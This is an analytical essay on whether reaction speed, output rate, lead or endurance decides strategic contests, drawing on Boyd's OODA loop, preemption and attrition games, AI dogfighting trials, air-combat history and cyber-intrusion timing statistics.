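# Which strategic competitions are decided by reaction speed, and which are not

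## What does it mean for reaction speed to decide a contest?

A strategic competition is a rivalry in which two or more sides, such as armies, firms, states or political parties, want something they cannot all have, and each side's best move depends on what the others do. The time available to act varies widely. A trader who spots a mispriced share may have a fraction of a second before somebody else buys it, while a state that wants a bigger navy than its neighbour has years. When people say that the faster side wins, as they tend to in both cases, "faster" can refer to several different advantages, only one of which is a short delay between an event and the response to it.

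The distinction began to matter more in practice once AI systems could act as well as advise. An *advice-only actor* is a person, firm or state whose AI answers questions and drafts plans while people take every action. An *autonomous agent* is an AI system that takes actions itself, without human approval of each step. In November 2020 the defence news site Breaking Defense reported that Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled briefing commanders from day-old charts while small units went into danger without current intelligence. The American military wanted AI to do the drudgery of staff work and leave decisions to commanders, which is close to the advice-only arrangement. A missile defence system would be an autonomous agent if its software both matched interceptors to incoming threats and fired the interceptors.

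Every action by an advice-only actor involves a human delay, because somebody has to read the advice, decide what to do and do it. Better AI can shorten the thinking that comes before, but the human delay remains. How much that delay matters depends on the contest.

### Four quantities that all go by the name of speed

*Reaction time* is the delay between an event and a side's response to it, including any human approval. Its importance depends on the *response window*, the period in which a response to an opening or threat can still change the result. In a *fast contest*, the response windows are shorter than the time people need to decide and act, while in a *slow contest* they are long enough for people to deliberate. A large rivalry usually contains both kinds. For example, a war that lasts years can include many situations that last only seconds.

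*Rate of output* is how much useful work a side completes per unit of time, regardless of how quickly it reacts to any one event. A shipyard that takes a week to answer a letter may still launch more ships a year than a competitor that replies the same day. Observers mistake rate of output for reaction speed more often than they do any other quantity, especially with AI agents, which tend to both react quickly and produce a lot. If a firm with a thousand agents finishes a program before its rivals, the cause may be the number of agents rather than how quickly each one reacts.

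A *lead* is how far ahead one side already is, measured in time or in accumulated stock. It can decide a race even when no side reacts faster than another. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can deter its rivals from racing for a patent. A small lead deters rivals much less if a firm that is behind, as measured by the expected time left until discovery, can leapfrog the leader. The leader may have gained its head start by reacting quickly, but once the lead exists, its effect doesn't depend on reaction speed.

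*Endurance* is how long a side can sustain the losses and effort of a contest. A side with great endurance can react late almost every time and still be competing at the end.

### The OODA loop and its critics

Much of the modern discussion of speed in strategy goes back to John Boyd (1927–1997), a United States Air Force colonel who spent his retirement expanding what he had learned from dogfights into a general theory of conflict. His OODA loop is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Each side observes what is happening and orients itself by working out what it means, drawing on experience, training and culture. It then decides and acts, which changes the situation that both sides must observe again.

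Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of his briefings, advises readers to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", or better still to get inside the adversary's loop. His reason was as much psychological as mechanical. A side that keeps changing the situation looks unpredictable, and its opponent cannot form a mental picture that fits what is going on. Boyd also recommended compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's, so he cared about the gap in speed between the two sides, which one side can widen by deceiving or obstructing the other without getting faster itself.

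The usual argument is that the advantage of reacting faster compounds. By the time the slower side acts, the faster side has already changed the situation, so the slower side's decision is out of date. Breaking Defense described an extreme case in which a commander orders units that no longer exist to reinforce positions the enemy has already overrun. The same article roughly estimated the length of a decision cycle as about a second for a fighter pilot, hours or days for a headquarters staff, and perhaps decades for a nation's strategic culture. These durations reveal a gap in the argument, because the advantage compounds only if the situation changes in ways that matter within the slower side's cycle. If nothing important changes in a day, day-old information is good enough, and a rival gains nothing by completing ten thousand cycles in that time.

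Boyd would have agreed with the common objection to the popular version of his loop, that judging correctly matters more than cycling quickly. Slightly East of New (2014), a blog on Boyd's ideas, quotes a slide that calls orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point where the main effort goes, because orientation shapes how one observes, decides and acts. The loop's founding case fits this reading, since INFORMS (2010) traces the American F-86's success over Korea to a cockpit with a wide field of view. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) warns that when orientation is wrong, faster processing may only hasten an inappropriate action. In Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, said that Boyd came to see quickness, which many people confuse with raw speed, as the crucial factor,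 and that a focus on absolute speed can mislead because opposing loops interact.

How much this objection matters depends on the response window. Suppose, for illustration, that one side answers each event in a second and is right half the time, while the other takes a minute and is right nine times in ten. A correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one. If windows last an hour and both sides can answer the same event, the faster side averages zero points per event and the slower side averages 0.8. If windows last ten seconds, the slower side can never answer in time, so its better judgement doesn't help it. The faster side still averages zero, and would have to be right more than half the time to gain from being the only one to answer.

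Another criticism concerns scale. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that a model of one pilot against another carries over to strategy, where many people run loops at different paces and depend on one another. Daniels also distinguishes speed from timing. A side that rushes through its own cycle may lose touch with what its adversary is doing, when it would have done better to wait for the moment of greatest comparative advantage. Boyd's defenders accept much of this. In *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Greenwood and Hoffman, two retired Marine Corps officers who admire Boyd, credit him with seeing that relative tempo matters, but they argue that strategy is less about making fast decisions than about understanding the right problem. They also point out that strategy is collective work, in which commanders, allies, staffs and specialists have to reach a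 shared view. One of their examples is War Plan Orange, the American plan for defeating Japan, which planners developed over thirty-five years.

Boyd's historical research has also been criticized. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Blind Strategist*, Stephen Robinson argues that the research was flawed and the conclusions drawn from it were poor. Greenwood and Hoffman find such criticism overblown, but they concede that Boyd was not a professional historian and that his choice of cases showed some bias. That bias matters because a theory based on hand-picked victories by the quicker side can't be used to estimate how often the quicker side loses. Boyd's loop is useful for naming the parts of a reaction, but it doesn't establish when a short reaction wins.

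### A test

Reaction speed decides a contest if shortening one side's reaction time, with everything else held fixed, would change the winner. Otherwise, something else decides it. Lawyers reason the same way when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act.

To judge whether reaction speed decides a contest, we have to hold everything else fixed. From the Green Notebook's *The Weakness of OODA* (2021) argues against overvaluing speed, using autocracies as its example. North Korea can attack without waiting for anyone's consent, so it almost always has the first move, but it does not get whatever it wants. This shows that a short reaction time is not sufficient for success, but it cannot show that reaction time is unimportant, because North Korea also differs from its adversaries in wealth, population and allies. To settle the question, we would have to compare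 North Korea with an otherwise identical North Korea that needed six months of debate before each move.

The size of the change matters too. Reaction time often works through thresholds, so cutting it from an hour to a minute may not affect the result, even when cutting it from twelve seconds to eight would reverse it. In a nearly tied contest, almost any small improvement would change the winner, so it makes sense to compare how much reaction time the loser would have had to save to win with how much extra output or endurance would have had the same effect.

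Four features make reaction speed more likely to decide a contest, and the most important is a short response window. Suppose side A reacts in time *a*, side B takes a longer time *b*, and the window lasts *w*. If each side can profit from an opening independently of the other, A's speed gives it an advantage only when *w* falls between *a* and *b*, because both sides respond in time if the window is longer and neither does if it is shorter.

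This arithmetic changes when the first responder takes the whole prize. A then wins every opening that lasts at least as long as *a*, because A's response closes it. B has to respond within A's reaction time, however long the opening would otherwise have lasted. Reaction speed can therefore decide a contest with long openings for anyone who faces a faster rival. If the prize is instead divided in proportion to effort, a competitor who responds an hour later loses about an hour's share.

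Reaction speed is more likely to decide a contest when the loss from reacting slowly cannot be undone, because the slower side then has no chance to recover using its other strengths. A firm that responds slowly and loses a customer for a quarter can spend money to win the customer back, and its other strengths may cover that cost. A pilot who reacts too slowly and is shot down has no later chance to use superior training.

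The remaining feature is surprise, meaning events that a side cannot prepare for. Reaction time includes only the thinking that has to happen after the event. A fuse breaks a circuit in milliseconds because an engineer decided months earlier what it should do. Similarly, a side that can foresee an event can decide on its response in advance and leave an instruction. Slow deliberation is therefore a disadvantage only for events that a side did not foresee, or foresaw but could not reduce to a rule.

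### A worked example

Suppose side A reacts in one second and side B takes an hour because a person must approve each response, but B produces 10% more than A in every hour that it works. Which side is "faster" depends on the contest.

If openings appear without warning and last ten seconds, A takes all of them. B's extra output makes no difference, and even an output advantage of 100% would not help. Nor would cutting B's reaction time from an hour to a minute. B has to react in under ten seconds to compete for any opening, and in under one second if the first responder takes everything.

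Now suppose the two sides spend two years building ships, factories or software, and the side with the larger stock at the end wins. Two years of round-the-clock work are 17,520 hours. If one unit is what A makes in an hour, A finishes with 17,520 units. B makes 1.1 units an hour. If a single event makes B stop for an hour to wait for approval, B works the other 17,519 hours and finishes with about 19,271 units, so it still wins by about 10%. Cutting B's reaction time to one second would add about one unit to its total. B could spend 66 days on the decision before A caught up.

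The result is different if the work keeps stopping. Suppose the project needs 5,000 approvals in sequence, and work stops until each one comes through. A's approvals take a second each, or 83 minutes in total over the two years. B's take an hour each, or 5,000 hours in total, which leaves 12,520 hours for work. Even at its higher rate, B produces only about 79% as much as A.

| Stops in two years | A's output | B's output | B as a share of A |
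|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,520 | 19,271 | 110% |
| 1,593 | 17,520 | 17,520 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 17,519 | 13,772 | 79% |

B breaks even at about 1,590 approvals. In general, if B's rate of output exceeds A's by a fraction *g* and A's delays are negligible, B stays ahead as long as it spends less than *g*/(1 + *g*) of the total time waiting. With *g* at 0.1, that limit is one-eleventh, or one hour of waiting for every ten hours of work. A side that produced twice as fast as its rival could wait up to half the time without falling behind. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the project, so it is the same for a ten-year build-up as for a two-year one if approvals keep coming at the same pace.

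Repeated delay therefore reduces output even in a slow contest. By the test, reaction speed decides the case with 5,000 approvals, because the two sides would tie if B's approval time fell to a little over 19 minutes, and B would win if it fell further. B loses because the delays add up, not because an opening closes or a rival gets somewhere first. B therefore has remedies that would be useless against a ten-second window: it can ask for fewer approvals, combine several into one, or do other tasks while one waits. If half of the 5,000 waits overlapped with useful work, B would still finish behind, but with about 94% of A's output.

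The example's assumption that A's one-second decisions are as good as B's considered ones favors A. If an hour of human review catches mistakes that would otherwise take more than an hour to repair, the approvals help make B productive, and removing them would make B react faster but produce less.

### Preemption games and wars of attrition

Economists and biologists have long studied when to move, and their models sort contests in a way that the test can use. *Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008) considers players who each make one irrevocable move, called stopping, which may mean firing, entering a market or giving up. The player who stops in *k*th place receives a reward *v*(*k*). In a *preemption game*, the side that moves first gains, so *v*(*k*) is at least as large as *v*(*k* + 1). In a *war of attrition*, the side that holds out longest gains, so *v*(*k*)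 is smaller than *v*(*k* + 1). With two players and a prize of 10, the first to stop gets the 10 in a simple preemption game, while the second gets it in a war of attrition, and the other player gets nothing in either case.

A war of attrition rewards the player who holds out longest, but waiting lowers a player's payoff, which is why anybody ever quits. The standard preemption game rewards the player who moves first, but the reward grows with time, which makes the game hard to play. Early work dealt with duels, in which two opponents approach each other and each shot becomes more accurate as the distance closes, so a duellist wants to fire late but before the other does. Another example is "grab the dollar", in which money lies on a table and the pot grows by one unit each period until somebody takes it. Suppose players who grab at the same time split the pot. If both plan to wait until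 it holds ten units, each can expect five, and either would do better by taking nine one period earlier. The same reasoning rules out waiting for any pot larger than two. At two, each player's half is one unit, the same as they would get by grabbing one period earlier.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, applied this logic to two firms deciding when to adopt an invention. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, restates the model in detail. Each firm has a reason to wait, because the cost of adoption falls over time, and a reason to hurry, because adopting first raises its revenue more than adopting second. For each date, one can compute the payoff to a leader that adopts then, to a follower that responds optimally, and to each firm if both adopt then. Both firms do worst if they adopt early at the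 same time, since each pays the high early price and neither has the market to itself.

Suppose, for example, that the follower's position is worth 30 whatever the date, while the leader's is worth 10 at the start and 5 more with each year of waiting, up to 60 in year ten. A firm with no rival would wait the ten years. If there is a rival planning to adopt in year ten, a firm could adopt just before then and get nearly 60. The rival could respond by adopting earlier still, and so on back to year four, when leading and following are both worth 30. In equilibrium one firm adopts at that point, and each firm is equally likely to be the one that does. Competition to be first has removed the whole advantage of being first, which Fudenberg and Tirole call rent equalization. They proved this result for two firms and found that it does not always hold for larger groups. They also found that both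 firms can wait and adopt late together if the gain from preempting is small enough.

Reaction speed decides a preemption game when the opening arrives unannounced, as a price change does. A player who can see the date coming can settle on it in advance and doesn't need to react. In the adoption example, short reaction times on both sides even destroy value, because each firm's readiness to move first brings the adoption date forward to year four. If one firm had been unable to move before year ten, the other could have waited until just before then and collected almost 60. The slow firm would still have received 30, so on these figures it would be no worse off for never leading.

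The war of attrition comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, wanted to explain contests that animals settle by display, without physical contact, in which the animal that carries on longer wins. For example, two birds may dispute a territory too small for both. The prize, *v*, is how much better it is to breed there than in the next best place, and both birds lose energy and breeding time while the dispute lasts. If one is prepared to lose *m*₁ and the other a smaller amount, *m*₂, the contest ends when the second gives up, by which time each has lost *m*₂. The winner then gets *v* − *m*₂ and the loser gets −*m*₂, so being prepared to stay longer doesn't add to the winner's losses.

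No fixed amount of persistence is stable in a population that plays this game. If all the animals stay for the same time, one that stays slightly longer wins every contest. If they all stay so long that the cost exceeds half the prize, the average contest is a net loss, and an animal that leaves at once does better. The stable strategy is to choose persistence at random, and Maynard Smith showed that it should follow a negative exponential distribution, with density (1/*v*)e^(−*x*/*v*) at cost *x*. With a prize worth ten days of display, about one animal in ten would give up within the first day and more than a third would be ready to go beyond the tenth. The average contest would last five days and cost each side half the value of the prize. Since each side wins half the time, its expected gain is zero.

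By this test, reaction speed does not decide the contest. A bird that notices within a second that its rival has left, rather than within an hour, saves an hour of display but wins the same contests as before. Faster observation does not help during the dispute either, because the model predicts that an animal should display at constant intensity and give no sign of when it intends to stop. Maynard Smith cites a study of Siamese fighting fish that fits this prediction rather well. The contests varied greatly in length, and there was no consistent difference between the eventual winner and loser until close to the end. In a human war of attrition, the winner changes when someone's costs fall or someone comes to want the prize more, and reaction time hardly matters.

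Arriving first may still matter if both sides treat it as settling the dispute. Maynard Smith showed that a convention such as "the later arrival retreats" can be stable even if the earlier arrival is no stronger and would be no more likely to win a long dispute. The convention needs only a difference that both sides can recognise and a favoured side that, if challenged, will hold out for longer than the prize is worth. The bird that found the territory first then keeps it without a contest because of its lead, though a quick reaction may have produced that lead.

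Many real contests are not purely one game or the other, because the best place in the order is somewhere in the middle. Park and Smith use the example of a radio station that gives concert tickets to the seventy-seventh caller. Nobody wants to ring early, and waiting by the telephone is a nuisance, so at first the listeners are in a war of attrition. Once enough of them have probably rung, the rest fear missing out and all ring at once. The rush comes earlier than the best moment to call, because anyone who expects a crowd wants to be just ahead of it. The listeners cannot see each other, so they decide when to ring by calculation rather than reflex. If they could see a public count of the calls so far, dialling speed would decide the contest in the last few seconds, though it would not have mattered before then.

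## Are dogfights decided by reaction speed?

A dogfight is a close-range fight between fighter aircraft whose pilots can usually see each other. Reaction speed ought to matter most in this kind of contest, because a chance to shoot lasts seconds at best, opponents try to surprise each other, and the loser gets no second attempt. Boyd based his OODA loop on dogfighting. In 2020 an AI agent beat an expert fighter pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight. Reflexes explain only part of that result, though many people took it as proof that machines would dominate air combat through faster reflexes. Most victories in real air combat do not come from dogfights between pilots who are aware of each other.

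### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether an AI agent could learn close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition from the perspective of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator and ran the trials. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, each wrote an agent that flew a simulated fighter against a single opponent.

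The laboratory also built agents for the teams to practise against, and trained the best of them by self-play. Each new agent learned by fighting a pool of earlier versions, and it met the stronger ones more often. Once it won often enough, the laboratory added a copy of it to the pool and began training the next version. The simulator ran much faster than real time, so an agent could fight a great many times.

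In August 2020 the agent from Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's agent in the final by 16 kills to 4. It then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, five times from neutral starting positions at different altitudes, and won every fight. It won most of them quickly at the merge, the moment when two aircraft flying towards each other meet and pass. In the last fight Banger survived the early merges by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the agent's turn, but still lost.

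The organisers tried to give both sides the same information. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the opponent's range, closing speed, heading and relative altitude, along with the health of both aircraft. Banger still had to read and interpret the display, whereas the agent received its data directly. The agent also had perfect state information, which DeMay and colleagues list among the unrealistic features of the trials. It never had to find its opponent with a radar that might lose track, or guess where an aircraft had gone after it passed out of view.

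According to Defense News, developers had not yet trained the 2020 agents to follow combat training rules or safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Banger, the human pilot, flew much as one would in a real F-16, against an agent with no such habits. But Banger also had an advantage, because a pilot in a headset feels none of the g-forces that would be exhausting in a real turning fight.

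The final against Lockheed Martin helps show how much reaction speed contributed. Neither agent had a human's reaction delay, yet Heron won four to one. DeMay and colleagues credit Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate head-on gun attacks, and they also attribute Banger's loss to accurate shooting. Accuracy is a different advantage from a short reaction time, but the two are hard to separate in a gunfight because a pilot who reacts late to a target's movements will also aim badly.

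Suppose two jets close at 1,000 knots, or a little over 500 metres per second, and their guns are effective within about 1,500 feet, the range that *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) gives for the early 1960s. Each pilot then has about 0.9 seconds between coming into range and passing the other. That is too short for a new decision, but both can see the pass coming and line up beforehand. They cannot prepare for a dodge at the last moment. A target that suddenly breaks into a 9 g turn will be at most 3 metres off its expected path after a quarter of a second, 11 metres after half a second and 44 metres after a full second. A pilot who takes a second to respond will therefore probably miss a jet such as an F-16, which is about 15 metres long. One who takes a quarter of a second loses only about 3 metres to an opponent who reacts instantly, so for that pilot steadier aim may help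 more than faster reflexes.

Testing whether reaction speed decided the match would require rerunning it with the agent's responses delayed by a quarter of a second and its aim unchanged. None of the five fights was run this way. Five fights against one pilot is also a small sample. An agent evenly matched with the pilot would win all five about once in 32 attempts, and by the usual 95% standard, the score rules out only a true win rate below about 55%.

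### Two game-playing systems with limited speed

Two other AI systems of the period did play under limits on their speed. One was AlphaStar, built by Google's DeepMind to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army while fighting in real time. In matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019, it beat two professionals 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about 350 milliseconds to respond, so it had no obvious advantage in reaction time. Critics objected that the average hid short bursts of faster play in the decisive battles, when AlphaStar controlled many units at once with a precision no person could match.

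DeepMind then tightened the limit. The version that Vinyals and colleagues described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and had to view the map through a movable camera, much as people do. It still ranked above 99.8% of the game's ranked human players. The cap limited how often AlphaStar could act, but AlphaStar still mostly avoided the misplaced clicks that people make.

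OpenAI Five, a system of five agents that played the team game Dota 2, comes closer to the experiment that the dogfight lacked. In 2018 OpenAI raised the system's reaction delay from about 80 milliseconds to about 200, near the human range, and reported no visible change in how it played. With the longer delay, it lost two matches to professional teams that August. In April 2019, with roughly the same delay, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to eight times as much training computation, and found that the newer version won 99.9% of games against the August version. Since reaction time had stayed about the same, the gain must have come from better choices, coordination and execution.

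These results show that an AI system can beat experts without superhuman reflexes, but not that reflexes are unimportant in the air. A Dota match commonly lasts more than half an hour, and a team that loses one fight can recover and win the next, whereas a pilot who loses a gun pass is out of the contest. A pilot with 0.9 seconds has much less time to make up for a slow response through good judgement.

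### Flight tests since 2022

DARPA and the Air Force later put AI agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. It made 21 test flights under AI control between December 2022 and September 2023. Defense News reported that it flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 over two weeks that September, at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other and made nose-to-nose passes. The X-62A began some fights at a disadvantage. The two safety pilots aboard never had to take over.

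Officials declined to say how many of the fights the AI agents won. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely. A win count would have meant little without details of how the testers had set up each fight, but its absence means that the 2020 simulation is the only one of these contests with a published score against a human pilot. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that the following May, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 at more than 550 miles per hour while it pursued a crewed jet. The flight was a display of confidence in the software, and it also had no score.

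By September 2026, mock dogfights by AI systems within visual range were routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and combat beyond visual range was the next step. The work announced in 2026 mostly concerned parts of air combat that the 2020 trials had left out. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. The aircraft has a kit from the VENOM programme that lets the pilot hand over control with a switch. These flights tested flight control, and DARPA announced no fight against an opponent. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports a plan to move from single aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months.

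Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) describes a further series of X-62A flights, in which the AI agent did not have perfect state information. The jet carried an infrared sensor that tracked a live T-38 training aircraft and passed the data to the agent, which flew to an intercept position. The agent completed 27 intercepts over eight flights. For each one, it had to find its way to a useful position using what a real sensor detected, which the 2020 winner never had to do, but it did not have to beat a pilot who was trying to escape or shoot back. The company published no win–loss record.

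The Swedish aircraft maker Saab started with combat beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that Saab's own agents had flown its Gripen E fighter in such scenarios after millions of simulated flight hours. Saab did not name an opponent or give a score. The tests have shown that AI agents can fly fighters through demanding manoeuvres, but public evidence does not yet show how often they beat human pilots in the air, or whether faster reactions would be the reason.

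### Most victims did not see the attack in time

Project Red Baron, a US Air Force study of air combat in the Vietnam War, reconstructed the loss of 75 North Vietnamese MiGs and 37 US aircraft between December 1971 and January 1973. In 67 of these 112 cases (60%), the crew apparently did not know that they were under attack. In another 24 (21%), they noticed too late to defend themselves. Stillion's summary that 80% were unaware combines these two groups. The pattern is older than missiles. Gerd Barkhorn, a German pilot with 302 victories in the Second World War, estimated that 80 to 90% of them were against unsuspecting targets.

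Some victims had ample time to respond. Stillion calculates that a typical Second World War fighter attacking from behind took about 35 seconds to get from the point where its victim could have seen it to firing range. An alert pilot can begin a turn in a small fraction of that time. These victims lost because nothing alerted them to the attack. If reaction time is measured from the start of the attacker's approach, theirs was effectively endless, but faster reflexes would not have shortened it. Only earlier detection by the pilot, a wingman or a sensor could have done that.

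Spotting another aircraft early was difficult even for an alert pilot. At long range, a pilot can pick out an aircraft only with the central part of vision, a cone about two degrees wide. Stillion estimates that a pilot searching a patch of sky 90 degrees wide and 20 degrees high has a 1 in 450 chance of spotting an aircraft seven nautical miles away in any one glance. At two nautical miles, the chance is about 1 in 5. Experienced attackers also came out of the sun or from below and behind, where the victim could hardly look.

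Reaction speed may have mattered in some of the 24 late sightings and in the 21 losses where the crew had more warning. Together those make up 40% of all losses, so quicker responses alone could have prevented at most that share. This figure doesn't cover the crews who survived. Red Baron documented 394 engagements between November 1968 and January 1973, and in 282 of them nobody lost an aircraft. Some of those crews may be alive because they turned quickly, so the loss figures understate the value of reacting fast.

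Even so, later tests supported the same conclusion. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the American military flew large mock battles over an instrumented range, then ran a simulator study with more than 1,200 planned engagements. The simulator study included long-range missiles, which many people had expected to make hardware the deciding factor. Stillion reports that the most important factor in the tests was consistently situational awareness, meaning how well a crew understood where everyone was and what they were doing.

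### Missiles and the move to longer ranges

Stillion assembled a database of 1,467 confirmed air-to-air victories from 1965 to 2013 to see how the fighting had changed. Even confirmed victories should be treated with some caution, because pilots tend to overclaim. In one period of the Korean War, American F-86 pilots claimed 45 victories over Soviet-flown MiGs, but the Soviets had lost 19. The Soviet pilots claimed 37, but the Americans had lost 14. Stillion accepts that the true total may be less than half of his count, but argues that the mix of weapons should still show the trend.

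The shift from guns to missiles was rapid. Israeli pilots scored 62 of their 66 claimed victories in the 1967 war with guns. In the 1973 war, guns and missiles were about even, with 83 and 79. Of the 498 victories claimed anywhere after that war, 440 were scored with missiles and 30 with guns. According to the database, one combat jet last shot down another with a gun in May 1988. Since 1990, most victories have come from engagements that began beyond visual range.

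In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition destroyed 33 Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft in the air and lost one F/A-18 to an Iraqi fighter. In 27 of those 33 engagements, radar aircraft (AWACS) had found and identified the target before the American fighters detected it, on average from more than 70 nautical miles away. Only four of the 33 involved much manoeuvring. In the long-range engagements, pilots typically picked up the target on their own radar at 42 nautical miles and fired at 10. At a closing speed of 1,000 knots, they would have almost two minutes between detecting the target and firing.

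At the same closing speed, a radar with ten nautical miles more range than the enemy's gives its pilot an extra 36 seconds, while reacting one second sooner gains a pilot only about a quarter of a nautical mile. A pilot with the worse radar could not plausibly react fast enough to make up the difference.

Stillion gives an example from the first day of that war. Lt. Cdr. Mark Fox was flying one of four F/A-18s on a bombing mission when two Iraqi MiG-21s approached head-on at supersonic speed. A radar aircraft warned Fox's flight when the MiGs were 15 nautical miles away, or 45 seconds at their closing speed. Within 20 seconds Fox and another pilot had each shot one down. They had to act quickly, but human reactions were fast enough because the warning arrived in time. If the MiGs had come from behind with no warning, the same reactions might not have helped.

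Close-range fights have become less attractive. A pilot with a modern helmet sight and heat-seeking missile can fire at any opponent in view, even one behind the aircraft. If both pilots fire before the first missile hits, both may die, so Stillion expects capable air forces to avoid such fights. A pilot who reacted quickly in one would often manage to fire back but still be shot down.

This evidence is limited because many of the recent victories were one-sided. The database has only 59 claims from after 1990, and Stillion notes that the United States has not fought a comparable power in the air since 1945. Two air forces with equally good sensors and missiles might detect each other at the same moment. A few seconds' delay in firing or turning away could then decide who survives. An AI agent would be most valuable in that kind of contest, so the missing results from the Gripen E trials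 matter more than another score from a simulated gunfight.

### Advantages built over years

The better sensor has to exist before the fight begins. For much of the Vietnam War, according to Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer*, American radar covered almost none of the area north of the 20th parallel, where air combat was most likely. Pilots there often had no way of knowing that a MiG was coming up behind them. One remedy began with identification equipment that Israel had recovered from MiGs shot down in 1967. In 1968 the US Air Force started Combat Tree, a programme to build a device that could trigger and read the signals MiGs used to identify themselves. Some F-4 fighters had the device by 1971 and could identify a MiG up to 60 nautical miles away, three times as far as their own radar could detect one.

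Missiles took longer to improve. In the bombing campaign of 1965–1968, the Sparrow, the main American radar-guided missile, succeeded in 8% of firings. Its success rate was 11% by 1972 and 51% for the Air Force in 1991, after engineers had replaced vacuum tubes with solid-state electronics and improved the guidance. Training also changed. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report* lists the study's recommendation that crews practise against real enemy aircraft or realistic substitutes, since few had met anything like the small, agile MiGs before going to war. The Air Force and Navy set up regular exercises of this kind over the following years.

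By the test in the previous section, shortening reaction time can reverse the result of a close fight between two pilots who know about each other. But earlier warning would have changed far more of the victories on record, and air forces obtain it through development programmes that leave people plenty of time to deliberate. A pilot in 1991 drew on more than twenty years of such work in a few seconds of combat.

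## When does a network intrusion turn on minutes, and when on months?

Criminals who break into a company's network to lock its files and demand a ransom can do their damage within hours, so the company may need somebody on watch overnight. A spy who breaks in to read a ministry's email may stay for more than a year. The spy may never set off an alarm, in which case a security team that answers alarms in a minute does no better than one that takes an hour.

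### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder first enters the network, perhaps by using a stolen password, deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. The intruder then spreads from the first machine to others, and eventually steals data or does damage. The defender may detect the intrusion at any point, or never. The last step is to remove the intruder, which means closing every route the intruder has opened.

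The defender's reaction time matters little at entry, which takes moments and usually depends on what the defender did beforehand. It matters most just afterwards, while the intruder holds a single machine that the defender can simply disconnect. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, from Google's incident-response business, advises defenders to act at this point because recovering from a wider attack is much harder. No response can undo the theft of a file once the intruder has copied it, but if the theft is continuing, each day sooner that the defender stops it keeps some data from being taken.

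### Breakout and hand-off times

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks *breakout time*, the time between an intruder's entry and first move to another machine. Among criminal groups, it averaged 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike calls that average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

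Suppose an analyst needs an hour to examine an alert and disconnect the machine, while software can do it in one minute. If breakout takes 29 minutes, only the software acts in time, so reaction speed decides whether the intruder spreads. Cutting the analyst's hour to 40 minutes would not help. Even the software is too slow for the 27-second breakout. The company has not necessarily lost, though, because an intruder on a second machine usually still has to find something worth stealing or destroying.

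An intruder who never leaves the first machine has no breakout time, so the average leaves out the attacks that defenders stopped earliest. CrowdStrike also sells products for responding quickly, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise the figure.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and pass the access to another group, which carries out the main attack. Mandiant reports that the median time between entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

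Groups that once advertised access on underground forums now often install their partner's malware during the initial infection, and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) notes that this may be automated. The hand-off now takes 22 seconds, 1,300 times faster than before, because the groups have already agreed to work together and nobody has to decide anything during it.

The second group can then start whenever it likes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the infection. It later destroyed backups and deployed ransomware, which locks a victim's files. The defender had those 70 minutes to disconnect the first machine, which is enough for someone on duty but not for someone who reads alerts the next morning. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's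 investigations, so the 22-second median applies to a minority of intrusions.

### Intruders who stay for months

*Dwell time* is the number of days an intruder is in a network before somebody detects the intrusion. Mandiant reported a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities.

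| Measure in 2025 | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, criminal groups | Entry | First move to another machine | 29 minutes (average) |
| Hand-off between groups | First group's entry | Second group has access | 22 seconds (median) |
| Dwell time, all cases | Entry | Detection | 14 days (median) |
| Dwell time, espionage | Entry | Detection | 122 days (median) |
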